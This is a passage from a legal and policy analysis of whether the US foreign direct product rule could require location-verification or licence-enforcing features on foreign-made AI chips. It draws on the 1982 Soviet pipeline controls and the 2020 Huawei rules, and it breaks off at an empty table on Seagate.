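# The US foreign direct product rule as a legal route to licence-enforcing AI chips worldwide

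## How US export law claims a chip made abroad

The foreign direct product rule is a US regulation that extends American export law to certain goods made in other countries because their makers used American technology, software or equipment. It covers almost every advanced AI accelerator, the type of chip that companies use to train and run large AI models. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, and many go to buyers in other countries without entering the United States. Can Washington still require features on these chips, such as a location check or a lock that disables the chip when a permission expires?

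The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require "chip security mechanisms" before export, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Whether the existing foreign direct product rule could impose this requirement worldwide depends on whether US law applies to the chip, whether it can be used to dictate the chip's design, and whether other governments and firms would comply. This section starts with whether US law applies, because the other two questions arise only if it does.

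### From the statute to the shipment

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports from the United States, reexports (shipments of a controlled item from one foreign country to another), and in-country transfers (changes of end use or end user within one foreign country). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

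BIS summarised its powers under ECRA in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a short notice that corrected the entry for AI chips. BIS may keep a list of controlled items, forbid unauthorised shipments, demand licences, and take "any other action necessary to carry out ECRA" that no law prohibits. None of these powers concerns how manufacturers design products, so a rule requiring chips to have a particular feature would have to rest on the licensing power or the catch-all. ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first, so such a rule could bind companies on the day it was published.

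The Commerce Control List sorts sensitive goods into entries, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips sit in ECCN 3A090. Each entry gives the reasons for control and points to the destinations for which a shipper needs an export licence, which is the government's permission for one or more shipments and can carry conditions. A licence exception is a standing permission: a shipper who meets the stated conditions need not apply for an individual licence. The 2025 text of 3A090, for example, offered one for powerful chips that their makers had not designed or marketed for data centres. (US agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of 2026. When BIS (2026) announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", it meant what everyone else calls AI chips.)

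An item is "subject to the EAR" if it falls within the jurisdiction that the regulations claim. Such an item does not necessarily need a licence, and BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, explicitly warns against confusing the two. All goods of US origin are subject to the EAR wherever they are. This includes an American office chair in Lyon, though its owner can ordinarily send it to Milan without a licence. Other parts of the regulations determine whether a shipment needs a licence, based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

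The direct product rule determines only whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR, not whether it needs a licence. BIS made this clearer in 2022, when it gathered the scattered versions of the rule into one section, 734.9, and explained their purpose in the Federal Register (2022). It moved the licence requirements for listed companies to a different part.

A chip can be subject to US export law even when its buyer needs no licence. This matters for a feature mandate because BIS can write conditions into a licence, but not if no licence is needed. BIS would first have to create a licence requirement for that buyer's country and then grant licences, or a licence exception, only for chips with the feature. Section 734.9 also lets BIS tell an individual company that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR and need a licence. Officials may do so orally if they follow up with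 written notice within two working days.

### What the chip contains and how its maker produced it

Under Part 734, US export law covers goods inside the United States and goods of US origin. A chip fabricated in a Taiwanese factory is normally neither, but the law can still cover it because of its American content or the American contribution to its production.

The content test is called *de minimis*. It compares the value of the controlled US-origin parts and bundled software in a foreign-made product with the value of the whole product. For most destinations, the product becomes subject to the EAR when the controlled US share exceeds 25%. For the few countries under the strictest US controls, in Country Groups E:1 and E:2, the limit is 10%. For example, a foreign accelerator board worth $20,000 with $3,000 of controlled US components has a 15% share, so on this test it is subject to the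 EAR if it goes to Iran but not if it goes to Brazil.

BIS has removed the allowance for some items, so any controlled American content brings them under US export law. It did so again in November 2026 for a new control on data centres that serve Chinese customers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A bare accelerator chip may contain no American parts, so a law based only on content would not cover it. The direct product rule can cover it because of how it was made. The rule has several versions, each of which combines tests of what the product is, which US inputs went into making it, and where or to whom it is going. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) compares the versions in a table. Three of them show how much the tests can differ.

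| Version | Product | US input | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Items on the control list for national security reasons | US technology or software so sensitive that recipients must give written assurances, or a plant that derives from such technology | Country Groups D:1, E:1 and E:2, which include China and Iran |
| Entity List, footnote 1 (the Huawei version) | Any item | Specified electronics, computing or telecoms technology or software, or a plant that derives from it | A deal involving a designated company, or an item bound for its products |
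| Advanced computing (AI chips) | Chips in ECCN 3A090 and related computers, boards and technology | Much the same specified technology and software, or a plant that derives from it | Anywhere in the world |

The United States introduced the rule in 1959 to stop Cold War adversaries from getting tightly controlled goods through foreign factories that used American technology. For about sixty years it covered only military and other sensitive items. The first Trump administration then extended it to ordinary commerce with named companies, especially Huawei.

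The national security version is the closest to that original purpose. BIS guidance from 2020, *General Prohibition No. 3*, required sensitive inputs, a sensitive product and a destination of concern all at once. In the Huawei version, BIS dropped the product limit and relied on who the buyer was. The AI chip version covers a narrow range of products but every destination.

The test of US inputs has two branches, and an item needs to satisfy only one. Under the first, the item must be the "direct product" of specified technology or software, which roughly means that it results immediately from using it. In the national security version, that technology or software must be of US origin. In the Huawei and AI chip versions, it only has to be subject to the EAR, and foreign technology can qualify. The 2020 guidance explains, for the Huawei version, that foreign technology can be subject to the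 EAR because of the *de minimis* rule or an earlier application of the direct product rule.

Under the second branch, the item must come from a complete plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of specified US-origin technology or software. A factory's equipment can therefore bring its chips under US law. A chip factory puts each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps, such as deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement, on machines from many suppliers. A machine counts as a major component if it is essential to production, and the definition explicitly includes testing equipment. The machine can be made in the US or abroad, as long as it is the direct product of the specified technology or software.

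This branch of the rule sets no minimum percentage or value for American content. One essential machine made with American technology is enough, even if the finished chip contains nothing American. BIS confirms in the questions and answers on its *Foreign Direct Product Rules* page that the Huawei version covers both finished and unfinished wafers. To avoid the rule, a factory would have to replace every essential machine made with American technology and also do without American design software. The US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply the leading factories in Taiwan.

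### One chip, test by test

Suppose a company in Munich, whose engineers are all in Europe, designs an accelerator for data centres. The engineers lay out the circuits with design software from a US vendor and send the design to a foundry (a contract chip factory) in Taiwan, which makes the chip on a line that includes American etching and inspection tools. The first customer is a data centre in Norway.

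The product test turns on a number, total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines in the text of 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), which neural networks run on. The formula multiplies by 2 because chip makers count each of these computations as two operations. A datasheet figure in teraflops already includes this doubling, so it doesn't need to be doubled again. The result is the total for all the processing units on the chip.

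Nvidia's datasheet for the SXM version of the H100 lists 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit work, but that figure relies on "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips some of the zeros. The rule counts dense calculation, without the shortcut, which halves the figure to about 989 teraflops. Multiplying this by 16 bits gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 8-bit mode gives the same TPP, because the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The formula includes bit length so that a designer cannot lower the score by quoting performance at a different precision.

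A chip falls into 3A090.a, the upper tier of the entry, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Nvidia's older A100, with 312 dense teraflops at 16 bits, only just qualifies at 4,992. A chip also qualifies if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The H100's density is about 19. The density test covers small, tightly packed chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. If the Munich chip reaches 500 dense teraflops at 16 bits, its TPP is 8,000, and it meets the product test.

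The chip meets the test of US inputs in two ways. The design software is very probably of a specified kind, which would make the chip its direct product. Even if the Munich engineers had written their own software, the chip would meet the test under the plant branch because of the etching tools used in Taiwan. The designers' nationality doesn't matter under either branch.

BIS set the destination scope of the rule for AI chips as "any location worldwide", and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule did not change it. Norway therefore qualifies, as would any other destination, so the Munich chip is subject to the EAR.

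Whether the sale needs a licence depends on where the chip is going, where the buyer is headquartered and who will use the computing power. Under the November 2026 rule, a sale to a Norwegian company for its own use in Norway needs no licence. The shipper would generally need one if the data centre were in Malaysia. It would also need one if the buyer in Norway were the subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the requirement follows the headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed this. (D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) A Norwegian-owned data centre could also trigger the requirement by renting out computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, which equals 1,500 of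 the Munich chips or about 760 H100s. US law claims the chip in all these cases, but BIS could attach a demand for a location check only in those that need a licence.

A reseller several steps down the supply chain may not know which tools were used to make a chip. To help pass this information along, BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier states that an item would be subject to the EAR under one of the direct product rules. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not regard it as all the due diligence a company must do.

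BIS places a heavier burden on the foundry. When a foundry or a packaging company ships an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer means it for data centres. Under the 2025 text, the foundry could rebut this with figures from an approved or authorised designer. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging company could attest that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. That limit rises somewhat in later years for packages without high-bandwidth memory. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers without approved or authorised status. Foundries already have to look at a customer's design before they ship, and a mandate could require them to check for security features too, which these rules don't cover.

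Part 734 also provides that complying with the EAR does not relieve anyone of obligations under foreign law. If Norway banned chips with remote locks, the Munich company would have to obey both governments.

### What a mandate could ask of the chip

Engineers and policy researchers had listed possible features well before Congress took an interest. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) included remote enforcement through hardware among the options but warned that some ideas still needed basic research. The proposals vary widely in how much they intrude on the owner, and the more intrusive ones are further from working.

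**Location verification** is the mildest. In the promising method, a trusted server called the "landmark" sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150*t* kilometres of the landmark. Light moves at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which brings the limit nearer to 100*t*. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need about 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark there over even a perfectly straight fibre, so it could not pass for a chip in Singapore.

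The chip needs a key that nobody can copy, firmware that signs the replies, and a network connection. If the key leaks, a cheap computer in Singapore can answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already hold a unique key for other security purposes, which is partly why the estimates are optimistic. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that a timing scheme in software alone looked feasible and relatively cheap. Avellar's later IAPS guide, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, collects methods of checking compliance that regulators could put in place in about a year. *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, goes further and describes the methods for tracking shipments, and even for restricting where a chip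 operates, as mature.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most careful assessment of locating chips by timing their replies to servers, and it is more reserved. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Timing came out ahead of other ways of geolocating a chip, and of inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail. It also scales better than sending inspectors. They describe the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and think the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. They say it produces leads that somebody has to follow up in person, since a chip that stops answering may be in China, in a warehouse or behind a firewall. They would let companies try different methods before BIS prescribes one, and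 would have a certified third party run the servers.

**Usage reporting** covers what a chip is doing as well as where it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report that grew out of a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, describes chips that produce verifiable statements about a training run's data, techniques or amount of computation without exposing the model. For example, ten thousand H100s that each sustain 400 teraflops for thirty days perform about 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Trustworthy counts from the chips would show that a developer had crossed that level.

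Some of the hardware needed for metering already exists. The H100 has internal counters for operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey that rates the feasibility of twenty such mechanisms. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware, so an owner who controls the firmware may be able to falsify them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering if the owner cooperates, but the weakest against a hostile owner. The survey rates metering that could survive an attack as "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype.

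Regulators who only want information about cooperative data centres can get it more easily elsewhere. Cloud companies' billing records already show who used how many chips and for how long, and classifiers using power draw and network traffic data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested those classifiers on customers trying to disguise their work.

**Run-time authorisation** is the most intrusive. The chip loses some or all of its function unless it holds a valid digital authorisation, which must be renewed when it expires. Much of the literature calls this "offline licensing", which is confusing here because the authorisation is data inside the chip and has nothing to do with the export licence for the shipment. In outline, an authority signs a message that names one chip and grants it an allowance of time or operations. The chip checks the signature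 against a public key fixed in its circuits, starts work and counts down the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until a new message arrives. The message can come on a memory stick, so the chip need not be online.

Each of these steps needs protection from an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. The protections O'Gara and colleagues discuss include one-way counters, secure clocks, protected memory, tamper-proofing and an independent power source. Without a one-way counter, the owner could save the chip's state on the first day and restore it whenever the allowance ran low. Petrie, one of the workshop report's co-authors, has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to check authorisations and switch off the logic around it. In Ansari's account, each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten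 thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but all of them are exposed on the chip's surface. The alternative is a single "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure, through which everything entering or leaving the AI chip must pass. This is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

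Ansari ranks enforcement inside the hardware among the least mature mechanisms, and argues that the goal should be hardware that shows signs of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, because no chip will resist a determined state forever. Evidence of tampering deters a cloud company in Oslo that wants to keep buying chips, but it does little to stop a smuggler who will not let an inspector in.

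There is still a case for the lock, partly a commercial one. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if regulators could reliably locate chips, and deactivate those found in forbidden countries, they would have less reason to restrict sales to third countries through which smugglers operate. They add that governments would probably need extremely high confidence before relaxing any existing control.

The state of the engineering also limits what BIS can usefully require, and when. Software location checks could be added to chips already in data centres if their owners install the update, but authorisation circuits have to be in the design before the foundry starts production. The export rule applies when somebody ships or transfers a chip, years after the designer has made that choice, so BIS would have to announce the requirement long before it could refuse a shipment for lack of the feature.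 Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need between eighteen months and four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. If development started at the end of 2026, the first compliant chips would appear between mid-2028 and late 2030, with wide coverage between 2032 and 2034.

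## The Soviet gas pipeline controls of 1982

In the summer of 1982, US export law prohibited several European manufacturers from delivering equipment to the Soviet Union, but their own governments wanted it delivered. The manufacturers delivered it with open support from US allies, defying a regulation that closely resembled today's direct product rule.

### How the embargo reached Europe

The pipeline was to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European firms had won much of the work. In December 1981 the Polish authorities imposed martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held Moscow responsible, and on 30 December he banned US sales to the Soviet Union of equipment and technical data for transmitting and refining oil and gas. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting its patented rotors for the machines that would pump the gas, according to the Congressional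 Research Service (1982). France and West Germany said they would go on supplying the pipeline.

The State Department opposed extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees. According to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982), a secret agenda paper from February, the department's reasons were that the extension would be "extremely divisive" in the alliance and that the legal authority over licensees was "murky".

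Reagan extended it anyway on 18 June. In the statement published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said that his aim was reconciliation in Poland, where little had changed since December. The new regulations took effect on 22 June. They required US permission for shipments to the Soviet Union of:

- American-made oil and gas machinery and parts that were already abroad;
- any oil and gas equipment, even if wholly foreign, from a company that Americans owned or controlled;
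- equipment that foreign firms had made directly from US technical data, or in a plant based on such data.

The technology provision, the last of these, had the same two branches as section 734.9, the direct product and the plant. It was narrower in one respect, because it applied only if the foreign firm had some legal tie to the United States, which the AI chip rule does not require. The firm might have given a written assurance when it received the data, or agreed by contract to follow US export rules. Or someone under US jurisdiction might have licensed the data or be earning royalties on it. Many firms had such a tie. According to a second brief by the Congressional Research Service (1982), US technology contracts had been required since the early 1950s to include a promise to obey US resale rules.

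### The American legal theory

The administration relied on section 6 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, a predecessor of ECRA. Section 6 let the president restrict exports "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" for foreign policy reasons. Congress had not defined that phrase, and *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984), a study of the main lawsuit over the controls, explains how each side interpreted it.

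Government lawyers argued that Congress had meant the phrase to reach as far as it did under the Trading with the Enemy Act, whose regulations covered foreign companies under American ownership or control. If the statute conflicted with international law, they said, US courts had to follow the statute. They also argued that a company controlled from Texas was American in substance, wherever it was registered. A technology licence, in their view, let a foreign firm use an invention without transferring ownership, so US jurisdiction continued for as long as the licence ran.

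Dresser Industries, a Dallas company whose French subsidiary had a pipeline contract, replied that US jurisdiction was narrower for foreign policy controls than for national security controls. It also said the United States had never before tried to control products made with technology exported before the controls existed, when the recipient had not agreed to obey later controls. Appleton found the government's reading of the legislative history persuasive and thought neither side had much legal authority for its position on retroactivity.

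### The Community, London and Paris reply

The European Community's *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (12 August 1982) called the controls unlawful and asked Washington to withdraw them. It first argued that a state makes rules for its own territory, whereas the United States was regulating what European companies exported from Europe.

A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, so the Community next argued that the companies were not American. It relied on the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, in which the International Court of Justice had looked mainly to a company's place of incorporation and registered office. This precedent is weaker than the Community suggested because, as Appleton points out, the court also said that no absolute test had found general acceptance. The technology provision needed a different argument, since many of the licensees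 had no American owner. Here the Community argued that "goods and technology do not have any nationality", and cited decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp in which judges had held that US jurisdiction ended once American goods were unloaded in another country.

The Community also argued that promises in private contracts could not justify the controls. It said that a government that encourages companies to sign such clauses is using them to get around the limits international law places on it, and that a company cannot sign away its own state's right to object.

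The *Comments* also noted that the Export Administration Act itself penalised US firms for joining foreign boycotts, including boycotts milder than the June controls. The United States had let companies honour existing contracts when it embargoed grain for the Soviet Union and trade with Iran, but this time it had not. The Soviet network also had enough spare capacity to begin deliveries on schedule without the new equipment. In a separate policy paper of the same date, the European Community (1982) put Siberian gas at under 4% of its total energy consumption even at full flow in 1990.

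Britain responded with the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which lets a minister designate foreign trade measures as damaging to British interests and then forbid companies to comply with them. The minister made the designation on 30 June, eight days after the US controls took effect. The UK government's *Statement and Order Concerning the American Export Embargo* (1982) covered both the original American regulations and the June extension. Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, records that on 19 July the trade minister Peter Rees told the House of Commons that British firms were at risk if they re-exported American parts or used technology under licence from American companies. He said the government would not hesitate to use the rest of the Act, and the opposition urged it to do so. In August the government forbade four companies to comply with the embargo, among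 them John Brown Engineering, which had turbines to deliver from Scotland.

France went further, requisitioning 21 compressors that Dresser France had agreed to supply and ordering the company to deliver them. The compressors used technology that Dresser France's American parent had licensed to it in 1976. Dresser told the American court that its French employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed the order.

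US government lawyers doubted that the company had acted unwillingly. They said that Dresser France had encouraged the French order and had not shown any attempt to get out of it. They also had a deposition from the head of Dresser's compressor group, who had the authority to tell the subsidiary which government to obey and had chosen to disregard the American controls.

### The Dutch judgment

In May 1982 Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company in Houston, agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones for the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help to find oil and gas. After the June regulations Sensor refused to deliver, saying that it had to respect the embargo, and the buyer sued. The District Court in The Hague decided the case, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), on 17 September.

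The contract didn't specify a governing law. The court held that Dutch law applied because the seller, Sensor, whose performance characterised the contract, was Dutch. Under that law, Sensor had to deliver the goods unless the American embargo excused it. The court therefore asked whether international law allowed the United States to impose the embargo on a company outside its territory. In the court's view, a state generally may not do this, so it considered the possible exceptions.

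The court decided Sensor's nationality under a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the United States and the Netherlands, which gives a company the nationality of the state whose law created it. Sensor was therefore Dutch despite its American ownership, and the United States could not regulate it as a US national.

The court then considered the protective principle, which lets a state act against conduct abroad that endangers its own vital interests. In Appleton's account of paragraph 7.3.3, the United States could invoke the principle against a subsidiary of an American company only if national security or national creditworthiness was at stake. The controls were meant to punish Moscow over Poland, which was a foreign policy aim and did not qualify. The Community had already reached the same conclusion because the administration had issued the controls under the foreign policy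 section of the Act, not the national security section, and so had not itself claimed that its security was at stake.

The remaining possibility was the effects doctrine, which covers conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects inside the regulating state, such as a foreign cartel raising prices there. The court could not see how a Dutch company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union could have such effects in the United States.

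Even where Dutch law governs a contract, a Dutch court may give effect to another country's mandatory rules if the contract is closely enough connected to that country. The court found no such connection here and ordered Sensor to deliver.

This ruling came from one lower court in summary proceedings, and it dealt with the ownership provision. The judges did not have to decide whether the United States could control a foreign company's goods because they were made with American technology, which is the claim it makes over AI chips. The Community's *Comments* are the closer precedent on that point, though they are one side's argument.

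### Penalties and withdrawal

On 26 August a Soviet ship left for Riga with three of the Dresser France compressors. Two hours later the Commerce Department asked its hearing commissioner for an order denying the company all export privileges, and got it the same day. Such an order bars a firm from taking part in any transaction involving goods or technical data exported from the United States. More denial orders followed as more equipment left Europe.

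| Company | Shipment | American input | Denial order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France; Creusot-Loire, its French customer | Three compressors | Technology licensed from Dresser Industries | 26 August |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | Two turbines | General Electric rotors | 4 September |
| John Brown Engineering (Britain) | Six turbines | General Electric rotors | 9 September |
| AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann (West Germany) | Two turbines | Rotors made under General Electric licence | 5 October |

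After twelve days the department narrowed the penalty for Dresser France to cover only goods and technology for the oil and gas business. Dresser had gone to court in Washington on 23 August, before the ship sailed, according to an order by Judge Green. It asked for interim relief twice and lost both times, most recently on 4 November. Neither ruling decided the question of jurisdiction.

No American court ever decided the case, because Washington dropped the controls and it became moot. Reagan announced the end of the sanctions on 13 November, and five days later the U.S. Department of Commerce (1982) published a final rule rescinding both the December and June controls. Reagan said that in return the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy, to tighten controls on strategic goods, and to coordinate their export credits to Moscow.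 France immediately said it was not a party to any such agreement. The existing pipeline contracts went ahead. Washington had been seeking similar measures from its allies since the winter, so it's hard to tell how much of this resulted from the June controls.

### Why the firms obeyed their own governments

The companies' factories and staff were in Europe, where host governments could punish the companies directly. The American penalty worked only by cutting off future supplies, and by August the companies already had what they needed for these shipments. Dresser France had held the compressor technology for six years. John Brown and Nuovo Pignone had General Electric rotors to build into their turbines, and AEG-Kanis could use rotors made under licence. The companies also wanted to be paid, so they would mostly have preferred to do what their governments demanded.

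Sensor followed the US rule until a Dutch court ordered it to deliver, even though the Dutch government and the whole European Community had condemned the rule. In the more recent dispute over the Nord Stream 2 pipeline, there was no counter-order like the French one. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022) recounts how the Dutch-Swiss company Allseas stopped laying that pipeline almost overnight because of the mere threat of US sanctions.

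### AI chips and the 1982 precedent

The Community's objection that technology has no nationality applies to the Munich chip as well as it did to a French compressor, and Voetelink makes the same point about current US export law. He asks why allies so seldom object, treats the pipeline protest as an exception, and suggests that foreign buyers have usually consented by signing contracts and end-user certificates that include US export terms. That explanation fits a chip designer that licenses American design software, but it fits less well for a data centre that buys finished chips from a reseller without signing such terms.

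The United States has a better argument under the protective principle now than it had in 1982. BIS justifies its AI chip controls largely by national security, the ground that the Dutch court accepted in principle but the Reagan administration had not used. The modern dispute over international law is partly about whether that ground would cover a chip on its way to Norway.

The larger change is that disobeying could now do a company more harm. A turbine maker that already had its rotors in the warehouse could finish the job and accept the penalty. A foundry can't protect itself by stockpiling in the same way, because it needs spare parts, software and servicing from American suppliers for as long as its production line runs. A denial order as broad as the one Dresser France first received could eventually stop the line for every customer, not only the one whose chips caused the dispute.

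The location of chip factories also helps Washington. In 1982 the governments that objected had the factories on their own territory, so France could requisition compressors that were in France. With AI chips, Germany could order the Munich company to sell its chip without a location check, but it could not order a foundry in Taiwan to make the chip. Norway, as a buyer, could requisition only the chips that had already arrived.

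Even that might achieve little with a licence-enforcing chip. The Dresser compressors needed no further permission from Washington once they reached Riga, but a chip that needs a new run-time authorisation every few months would stop working if the holder of the signing key refused to issue one. A court in Oslo has no power over a key held in California. A European government that objected would have to act before the chips were made, by banning locked chips from its market or requiring that the signing key be kept in Europe. It would also need a designer and a foundry willing to supply chips on those terms.

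## Huawei, from the 2020 rule to the 2025 warning on its own AI chips

In 2020 BIS imposed an export rule on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips, and foreign factories complied. Within four months TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, had stopped shipping to Huawei, one of its most important customers. When the US imposed a similar rule in 1982, European governments ordered their manufacturers to disregard it.

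### From sensitive products to a named customer

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. Anyone who sends a listed organisation an item subject to the EAR generally needs an export licence. The listing left a large gap, because many of Huawei's chips were not subject to the EAR. Huawei designed them and a foundry in Taiwan made them. They had little American content and weren't sensitive enough to fall under the national security version of the direct product rule.

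BIS first tried to close the gap on 15 May 2020, with an interim rule in the Federal Register (2020) that marked Huawei's entries on the Entity List with a "footnote 1". US law now covered chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs, on equipment derived from specified US technology, if the seller knew they were going to Huawei. It also covered the design files, if Huawei's engineers had created them with specified software. Because the rule didn't cover chips designed by other companies, Huawei could still buy a standard phone chip from one of them, even if it came off the same production line.

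Three months later BIS dropped the design test. Its final rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), covers what these factories make "no matter from whose design". A seller needs a licence if Huawei is the buyer, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. The seller also needs one if it knows the item will go into a part or equipment that Huawei makes, buys or orders. Suppose a Japanese company makes image sensors on a line with American tools and sells them to a Korean company that builds camera modules. If the Japanese company knows Huawei has ordered the modules, it needs a US licence to ship the sensors to Korea, even if they aren't advanced and have no military use.

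BIS invited comments on the May rule and received eleven. Some pointed out ways Huawei could still obtain foreign chips, so BIS widened the rule. It also said the gaps had created "an uneven playing field" for companies whose comparable products were already under US law. An industry association asked for an exemption for older analogue and radio chips, of kinds sold since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. Another commenter asked when factory equipment counts as "essential". BIS replied that any equipment in the listed categories is essential if a factory uses it at any stage of production, including inspection, testing and quality assurance. The disk drive maker Seagate would later pay $300 million over that definition.

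Both rules took effect a few days before the Federal Register published them. The only grace period covered chips already in production on 15 May, which factories could ship until 14 September. A producer asked for two more months, but BIS refused, saying nobody else had asked. BIS would also presume that it should refuse licences, except for items that could support only mobile networks older than 5G, which it would consider case by case.

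The August rule also listed 38 more affiliates, mostly Huawei's cloud businesses and laboratories, from Buenos Aires to Bangkok. BIS has since used the same kind of footnote for other organisations. Footnote 4, from 2022, covers nearly a hundred organisations that BIS connects with advanced computing in China, and footnote 5, from 2024, covers more than a dozen chip factories.

### What the foundries did

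Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began cutting off Huawei before the rule was final. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, executives said the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship to it after 14 September. They still expected dollar revenue to grow by more than 20% that year, and other customers were already taking up the capacity Huawei would leave.

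One analyst on the call asked whether TSMC would consider building an advanced production line without any American equipment or technology over the next five or ten years. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered that technological progress without them would be "extremely difficult" and that the company was not working on such a line. TSMC also had plans for a factory in Arizona with federal support, which it had announced on the day the May rule took effect.

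In October, TSMC confirmed that it had stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Won’t Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (2020). BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* collects other suppliers' public statements from that autumn. STMicroelectronics, based in Geneva, stopped shipping on the same day as TSMC. SK Hynix of South Korea applied for a US licence, and the Taiwanese memory maker Macronix asked the US government for relief. Sony, Kioxia, Renesas and other Japanese chipmakers looked for customers to replace Huawei.

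So companies outside the United States will obey the direct product rule without a court order, and at least one will do so while the rule is still provisional. A company that applies for a licence also concedes that US law applies. But the rule was fairly easy to obey. TSMC complied by declining orders from one customer at a time when others wanted the capacity, and no host government told it to do otherwise. A requirement for location checks or locks would affect every buyer of advanced AI chips. Designers would have to do new engineering work, and a foundry could not comply just by turning away a customer.

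TSMC's compliance was also incomplete. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a chip made by TSMC. Two people told Reuters that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation (The Japan Times, 2025). According to Taiwan News, TSMC said it had sent Huawei nothing since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating. It also suspended shipments to Sophgo. As of April 2025, the Commerce Department had taken no formal action against TSMC.

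A rule that depends on who the customer is works only if the seller knows the customer's identity, so BIS later required foundries to check. The Sophgo chip also illustrates a problem with requiring chips to include a US licence-enforcing feature. A foundry builds the circuits its customer designs, so a designer secretly working for Huawei would have had good reason to leave the feature out, and enforcement would have depended on the foundry noticing that it was missing.

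### Seagate's disk drives

Hard disk drives are very different from AI chips, so they help show how far the rule reaches. A drive stores data on spinning disks with a magnetic coating. A tiny block called a slider floats just above each disk, carrying a writer to record data and a sensor to read it. Factories make sliders from wafers, using some of the same types of equipment as a chip factory.

Seagate had plants in China, Northern Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United States. BIS based its case on machines from two suppliers not named in the order.

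| Machine | Supplier | What it did |
|---|---|---|
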